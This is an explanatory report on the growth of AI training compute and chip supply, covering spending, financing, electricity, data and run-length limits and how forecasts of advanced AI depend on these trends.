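The training compute of the largest runs grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Growth of 5× a year would have put Grok 4 at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.4 times the actual figure. Another year of 5× growth after Grok 4 would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4's. The largest runs may have stopped growing for that year, but it is more likely that companies disclosed too little about newer models for outsiders to estimate their training compute.

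### The prediction that cost would break the trend

Lohn and Musser, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in January 2022 that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. They based their estimates on the rental price of Google's TPU v3, about $450 for 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP at full speed. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, and training a model on that trend at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By October 2024, training one model would have cost more than the Apollo program's yearly budget, scaled to today's economy, and by June 2026 more than US GDP.

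Falling computing prices would have only slightly delayed the date when the cost passed GDP. That date would have been November 2026 if the computation bought per dollar had doubled every four years, or May 2027 if it had doubled every two. Demand that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in less than a year, so even a large error in the assumed price changes the date little.

The supply of chips led to a similar deadline. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centers each year. On that assumption, a single model would have needed all of them for three years by the end of 2025. They expected their estimate to be too high, and it probably was. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, sold only about 1.3 million of its main AI chips in 2023, although Lohn and Musser also counted weaker chips. A third problem was that larger models have to be split among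 more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data.

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend predicted. They were right about the break, and CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also found slower growth at the start of the 2020s. But they also expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on larger amounts of computation. That prediction has held up badly, because training compute grew 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Growth can become unaffordable at 11.5× a year and still continue for years at 4× or 5×.

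They also underestimated what companies would pay. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they described as affordable for a nation-state. By March 2025, one company, xAI, had a supercomputer with 200,000 AI chips that cost about $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

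### New chips and the compute stock

Epoch AI tracks the supply of AI chips in a separate series, estimated mainly from companies' financial reports. In January 2026 it reported that supply had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. In October it reported growth of 2.5× a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the later starting date rather than from a slowdown during 2026.

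Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* explains that the January trend was fitted to the computing power sold each quarter, the same quantity as in October. The January announcement described its figure as growth in total available computing capacity, which sounds like the compute stock. The stock and quarterly sales grow at the same rate only if that rate has been steady for a long time.

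Sales grew unevenly. Adding up the chips in Epoch AI's January table gives these totals:

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 91,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 534,000 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,361,000 |

Growth was slow in 2022, but sales rose 5.9-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The January fit averaged over the slow year, the surge and the more moderate growth that followed, while the October fit left out the surge.

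The data also cover more companies from 2024 onward. The January table has no entries for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before then, although these companies already made AI chips. In the first quarter of 2024, their chips made up a quarter of the total. Unless Epoch AI corrected for this, adding them raised the fitted growth rate by roughly a tenth. Some entries are also rough. Epoch AI gives a range of 467,000 to 647,000 for Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s in that quarter, and describes part of its Amazon data as speculative.

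Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. It is hard to tell a lasting slowdown from a pause between chip generations with only about ten quarters of data. By the end of July 2026, when the last quarter in the data ended, Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them. Other suppliers can also change the total quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and they were more powerful on average.

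The largest sites have grown faster than total sales. In August 2024 the largest was a Google data center in Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI). By November 2026, Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million. This growth came from concentrating chips in fewer places as well as from making more of them.

### Better chips or more money

A company can increase training compute by getting more computation per dollar or by spending more dollars. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 1.49× a year and the cost of training leading models 3.5×. Together they give

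1.49 × 3.5 = 5.2× a year

which is close to the measured 5×. Since the two factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms. The share from better chips is

ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 = 0.40 / 1.65 = 24%

Improvements in chip price-performance therefore account for about one in every four doublings of training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Because the rate of price-performance improvement is uncertain, its share could be between a fifth and a third.

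This calculation combines a price-performance figure that starts in 2023 with a training trend that starts in 2020. Price-performance also improved in jumps, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. Earlier progress may have been slower, since Lohn and Musser cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled only every three to five years in the decade before 2022. At one doubling every four years, better chips would account for a tenth of 5× growth. But those estimates probably leave out much of the benefit of shorter number formats, which mattered a great deal for AI.

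A study of 500 AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues provides a check, because it measures performance and cost over the same period. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading supercomputers doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew 2.5× a year and cost grew 2×, so performance per dollar grew 1.26× a year, again a quarter of the growth on a log scale.

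| What grew | Growth per year | Price-performance | Spending | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5.2× (product) | 1.49× | 3.5× | 24% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 1.26× | 2× | 25% |
| All AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.7× | 44% |

Better chips matter more for total sales because spending on all AI chips has grown more slowly than spending on the largest training runs. The leading developers' budgets have also grown faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing rises about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These budgets include the cost of running models for customers, so they are not a direct measure of training costs.

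### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters as the most important cause since 2018, accounting for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest. It attributes about a third to longer training, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. Better chip utilization added little, but only 22 models had data on it.

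Faster chips account for a quarter of the growth in the physical breakdown, and better price-performance accounts for a quarter in the financial breakdown, but the two measure different things. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the speedup counts as a better chip in the physical breakdown but entirely as higher spending in the financial one, because a dollar buys no more computation. Nvidia's prices per chip have risen, so some of the gain in speed belongs under spending. Longer runs also cost more because they occupy the chips for longer.

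The share of growth explained by longer training runs depends on the period. Since 2020, training time has grown about 1.4× a year, which explains only a fifth of 5× annual growth. If longer runs explain a third of the growth since 2018, they must have lengthened faster before 2020, unless the two estimates use different models. This source of growth is also limited, since Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile.

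Training Grok 4 took 1,600 times as much computation as training GPT-3, an increase that came from both better hardware and longer training. GPT-3's original training took two weeks, but xAI's Colossus could repeat it in under two hours, according to Epoch AI. More and faster chips therefore account for a factor of about 170. At the same utilization, Colossus would need about four months for a run of Grok 4's size, so longer training accounts for the remaining factor of nine or ten.

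### Why FLOP counts can mislead

Counting rated FLOP/s works best when arithmetic limits the speed of the task, which is often not the case when running a finished model. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chips must read large parts of the model from memory. The chips' speed then depends heavily on the memory and on the connections between chips, which the H100-equivalent does not measure.

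Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of how well different chips run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The chips' combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while their rated 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Each unit of rated computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips.

These ratings can be misleading. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for China, counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table because its arithmetic is slow. It is a poor substitute for an H100 in training large models, but it reads from memory slightly faster, so it can be far more useful for generating text than its rating implies.

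## Can the growth of AI computing power continue?

Chip sales cannot grow 2.5× a year indefinitely, nor training compute 5×, because the cost would eventually exceed the world's output. Forecasters disagree about when growth will slow. The case for several more years of fast growth has five premises:

1. Chips keep providing more computation per dollar.
2. Companies keep raising their spending.
3. Suppliers can deliver enough electricity, chips and other equipment.
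4. Developers can train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.
5. Nobody stops the growth, whether voters, governments or the developers themselves.

If one premise fails, growth will usually slow rather than end, so it matters how large each slowdown would be.

### Chips keep improving

The price-performance of AI chips has improved about 1.49× a year since 2023. Epoch AI uses a lower rate of 1.35× (confidence interval 1.25× to 1.47×) in its work on the length of training runs. The main reasons to doubt that this improvement can continue are that transistors are getting more expensive and number formats can't get much shorter. But energy efficiency still has room to improve, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the H100's rated efficiency.

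Buyers would also get more computation per dollar if chipmakers' profits shrank. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about the cost of training systems, expects most of Nvidia's margin to disappear by 2030, which would make data centers with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. This one-time gain would equal one to two years of progress at the recent rate.

Spending on chips has grown about 1.7× a year. If that continued but chips stopped improving, sales of computing power would still double every 16 months, instead of every nine.

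### Spending keeps rising

Five companies pay for most of the new data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. Epoch AI fitted trends to the companies' accounts from spring 2023 to early 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, grew 23%. On these trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary, reports that this had already happened by the second quarter.

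The timing of the crossing point varies widely by company. On these trends, Oracle had passed it by mid-2026 and Amazon was reaching it, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The companies did not cut back as the crossing approached. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

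If the five companies could spend only what their operations bring in, spending would grow 1.23× a year instead of 1.7×. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, the computing power they buy would then grow

1.23 × 1.49 = 1.8× a year

instead of 2.5×. To avoid this slowdown they need outside money, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

AI developers depend on outside money even more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, financed a $50 billion expansion that it announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. The money goes to a separate company that buys the machines and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the chip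 supplier Broadcom covers most of what the lenders can't recover by selling or re-leasing the machines. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for five data centers under a similar arrangement, with Google backing the rent.

The guarantee made borrowing cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part of the TPU debt but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. They were still willing to take some risk on Anthropic alone. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

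However, the guarantors earn money from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to pay lenders just as its own sales declined. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

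Continued lending depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. According to *Fortune*, it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast.

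Demand looks strong enough for growth to continue for now. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a large language model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) processed by AI providers has grown about 10× a year. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small models, which need less computing power. But the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which also suggests that supply was short (Epoch AI).

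### Suppliers can deliver power and chips

The most detailed study of physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024. For each of several inputs, it estimates how large a training run could be in 2030 if that input were the only limit.

| Limit | Supply available in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
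| Electricity across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Given all the limits, the study concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is likely feasible. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, and reaching it would mean continued growth of 4× a year from 2024. Starting from Grok 4, training compute needs to grow only about 3× a year to reach that size by the end of 2030. The study doesn't predict that anyone will pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

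**Electricity.** The study expects power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But the study expects chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

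27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 gigawatts

The largest site in late 2026 had about one gigawatt of computing equipment. Reaching 5.6 gigawatts by late 2030 would take growth of about 1.5× a year, much less than the recent 2.3×.

The study's forecast for total supply now looks too low. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to 30 in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world total was about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Even if only half of that was in the United States, the country already had half the capacity forecast for 2030.

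Grid connections are a bigger obstacle than money. In 2024, building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20% to the cost of the chips. The study expects this to reach 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. But new US transmission lines take about ten years, power plants wait an average of five years to connect, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) likewise argues that the US has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centers.

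According to the IEA's November 2026 outlook, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and some will never be built. The companies with the largest projects have so far avoided the worst delays, since the biggest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years (Epoch AI).

In 2024, shortages of fast memory and of packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, limited the supply of AI chips. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity that year and then expand it by 60% a year through 2026. The study assumed that the number of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 1.44× faster each year, so total computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The measured rate of 2.5× is within that range.

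A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5×, total sales will pass 100 million in 2027.

The IEA still listed packaging, memory and power equipment as scarce in November 2026. Suppliers of turbines, transformers and copper wire may also hesitate to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that, at normal margins, these suppliers' new factories pay off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A data center owner can profit from a shorter boom.

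**Data.** The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, roughly 30 times as much as the largest training sets known in 2024. Under the usual rule that model size and data should grow together, that is enough for a training run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could add about as much again. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic because mixture-of-experts models need more data for the same computation. It estimates that one trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, and they can use models to write new training data. The study estimates that using models to write data would roughly double the computation needed, and it treats data as the least certain limit.

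**Communication delays.** Chips must exchange results after each training step before the next can begin. Signals take about 110 milliseconds to make the required two trips around a fiber loop linking data centers across the United States, so a 300-day run could have at most 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per step, that would still allow about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than the other limits do.

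### Training runs get longer or use more of the chips

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by running them for longer. The benefit shrinks because a run that starts earlier has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year and that price-performance improves 1.35×. A dollar of computing that starts a year earlier is therefore worth 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times less. If the run lasts d years, its useful size is proportional to

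d × 4.05^(−d)

This is largest when d = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. The uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

| Length of run | FLOP, relative to 8.6 months | Useful size, relative to 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 50% | 82% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 140% | 94% |
| 24 months | 280% | 46% |

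The limit on run length is gradual. A one-year run is only slightly worse than a run of the best length, but going from 4.3 to 8.6 months doubles the computation for a gain of just 21%. The formula assumes that developers can't switch to better methods during a run. If they can, longer runs lose less.

Training times have grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from 5× a year to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

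OpenAI and Anthropic still have room to grow faster than the world's total AI computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half. If the two companies' computing power grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, a combined share of 20% would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

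After that, the leading developers' computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of world output, would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Nobody stops the growth

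In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A local vote against a project may only move it elsewhere. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would have 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028 (Epoch AI), more than any site had in 2026. But replacing a site takes time, because its value lies largely in its permits and grid connection. Many local refusals could slow growth even without a national limit.

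National rules have so far restricted who gets chips more than how many the world makes. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cap the size of models. US export rules keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which is probably one reason a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Developers can also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At 5× a year, training compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, so one such delay hardly affects the trend. The delay also doesn't reduce the number of chips, which can serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. A lasting slowdown would require longer delays by several companies, or smaller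 chip orders.

### Why larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that even if all five premises hold, growth may slow because larger projects take longer to finish. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next one. Each stage also takes longer than the one before.

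| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
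| $300 billion | Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or about one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman applied this to OpenAI, whose computing equipment was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030.

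A simple reconstruction shows how longer lead times delay the date. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 2.2× is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each 2.2× step adds about four months to the lead time. If the first step takes one year, the next four take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. After these 8.4 years the equipment is worth about $770 billion, and reaching $1 trillion takes most of another year. Starting from mid-2025, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2034, close to Edelman's estimate of 2035.

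The result depends heavily on how fast lead times grow. If they grow by only four months per tenfold expansion, which Edelman also considers, the same calculation moves the date to early 2032. Some projects are also built much faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one to two years.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the model overestimates how long construction takes. Edelman expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later projected that it would be the world's largest in January 2028. Investors also waited less than the model assumes, since lenders financed Anthropic's expansion before its revenue surged. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its growth had not slowed either.

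Plans for the largest sites suggest some slowing. Colossus 2 had 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, and Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million fourteen months later. That is growth of about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since 2024. The projections may miss some sites, since Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Chip factories, which have the longest lead times in Edelman's table, are also a more serious test of the argument than data centers. The industry has not yet needed $300 billion for one developer's chips.

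### What happens if spending levels off

*Slowdown After 2028* expects growth to slow more sharply. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026, while their cost rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. If the cost keeps growing 2.35× a year, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

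Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only through better price-performance, which improves by 1.4× a year according to the post. The systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. At that rate of improvement in price-performance, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter on the post argued that flat spending would force chipmakers to cut their margins and that factories would keep expanding. The commenter estimated growth of 1.56× a year, which would shorten the next 2,000-fold increase from 22 years to 17. The author answered that removing the avoidable margins would save less than three years in all. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 1.49×, the increase would take 19 years. All these estimates imply a large slowdown, so the date when spending levels off matters more than the disagreement about price-performance.

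That date is hard to predict from the cost alone. In 2022, Lohn and Musser underestimated what companies would pay, and Epoch AI notes that on current trends the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than could have been known when the post was written in 2025. That growth makes $140 billion systems more plausible, but revenue still might not support systems five times as expensive two years later.

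Growth in the compute stock would slow more gradually than growth in the largest training systems. Suppose the stock has just tripled, so that two thirds of it is new, and spending then stays flat. The next year's purchases add 0.67 × 1.49 = 1.0 times the existing stock, so the stock still doubles. Developers could use the extra chips for experiments or for customers even if no single system grew much larger.

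### Whether carbon limits growth

A carbon price would hardly slow AI training. In January 2026, Google's TPU v6e had a compute carbon intensity (CCI) of 125 grams per 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would emit

10^27 FLOP × 125 grams per 10^18 FLOP = 125,000 tonnes

At $100 a tonne, the carbon would cost $12.5 million.

The hardware costs far more. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, including its share of the data center, at about $55,000, and assumes that training achieves 40% of the peak speed, or 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The run would occupy 31,700 chips for a year. Over a six-year life, each chip costs about $9,200 a year, so the run uses up about $290 million of hardware. The carbon price adds 4%, and would have to be about $2,300 a tonne to double the cost.

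This comparison combines emissions from a Google chip with the price of an Nvidia one, and the 125 grams include credit for Google's clean-power purchases. Using the v6e's location-based figure of 354 grams for 2023, the carbon would cost $35 million, or 12% of the hardware cost. Price-performance improves by that much in less than four months. Counting electricity, staff and failed experiments would make the carbon share even smaller.

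A cap on emissions would matter much more. If emissions from AI chips could not rise, computing power could grow only as fast as carbon per computation falls, which on Google's new chips has been by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year. No such cap applies to AI. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that large cloud companies had promised to become carbon neutral by 2030, but doubted that they would keep these promises under strong commercial pressure.

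Carbon capture would be affordable but slow to arrive. By the 2024 study's figures, fitting a gas plant with it raises the plant's construction cost from about $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt and adds about 4 cents per kWh. For an H100 that costs $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts with its cooling and other equipment, the two increases total roughly $5,700 over five years, or 19% of the chip's price. However, nobody had yet used the technology on gas plants at scale, and according to the study, it probably would not be ready for wide use by 2030.

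Climate policy is therefore more likely to slow growth through permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines than through a carbon price. A developer can pay a carbon price immediately, but US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman expects these reviews to be less of an obstacle under the current government, which supports faster construction.

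## How AI forecasts depend on computing growth

People have used computing trends to predict human-level AI since at least the 1980s. Early forecasters estimated how many calculations a brain performs per second, then extrapolated Moore's law to find the year when a computer would perform as many.

### Matching the speed of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI programs improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to be as powerful as a human brain in the 2020s. He based this estimate on the retina. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the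 retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method and predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted a date of 2010 in 1988 but changed the date to 2040 in 1999. The group still thinks the method has done surprisingly well compared with what most people expected at the time.

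Hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed on schedule. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, ten times his estimate if one operation counts as one instruction. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 performed a few trillion instructions per second, so even at the pace of Moore's law, supercomputers would have reached his estimate by about 2010. Human-level AI did not follow, because it also requires the right program, and finding one by training takes far more computation than running it. A machine running at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain would need 100 years to train GPT-3 and about 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

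### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the cost of training transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper forecasts the year in which someone could afford enough computation to train such a system.

To estimate how much computation is enough, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of "training" produces general intelligence. That amount is open to interpretation, so the model averages six hypotheses, called "biological anchors". One is based on what a brain computes while a person grows up, and another on what all animal brains computed over the course of evolution.

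Three trends determine which AI training runs are affordable: hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more on their largest runs, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Spending can rise to about 1% of US GDP, after which it can grow only as fast as the economy. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

The forecast in *Biological anchors* now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay from 2026, compares the forecast's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. The estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. The spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, has not mattered yet, since the largest training systems of 2026 cost less than a tenth of that. Cotra left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year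 when it was closer to 200%.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms instead improve fastest on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least work of any part of the model.

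Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. On a log scale, about three quarters of the gap comes from algorithms and the rest from hardware, spending and longer training runs. Cotra underestimated all four. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the scale of the problem in Cotra's model, takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual one.

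The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the choice of anchor, although critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors. If the true requirement were ten times higher, the date would be 1.8 years later at growth of 3.6× a year and one year later at 10.7×. According to the essay, keeping only the most plausible anchor also barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing. The conclusion did depend on one or two inputs, but the decisive one turned out to be algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research noted that Cotra had entered some growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast too confident.

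A later model by Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up research and originally gave a date around 2040. In 2025 John Crox updated it and got 2030. Faster growth in effective compute accounted for a little over half of that change. The rest came from a higher estimate of how much research AI could already automate.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The scenario's computing figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which multiplies several growth rates.

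| What grows | Assumed growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of chip area | 1.35× | Epoch AI's past trend and Nvidia's plans |
| Chip area produced | 1.65× | Expansion of packaging and fast memory |
| World compute stock | 2.25× | Product of the two rows above |
| Leading company's share of the stock | 1.5× | Projected concentration of chips |
| Leading company's computing power | 3.4× | Product of the two rows above |

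Suppliers planned to expand packaging and memory production by about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to double production, but subtracted some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make.

Dean's forecast has been slightly too low so far. It put the stock of AI chips at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the stock would then grow only 1.7× a year.

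The scenario's dates depend more on how much AI speeds up research than on these rates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind them. With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a company's best programmers, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
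|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, not only researchers | About 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about the growth of task length | About 1 year |

The model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, is easier than the last. Changing this assumption had a larger effect than slowing computing growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that if the time horizon instead grew at a steady exponential rate, the full automation of coding would come five years later.

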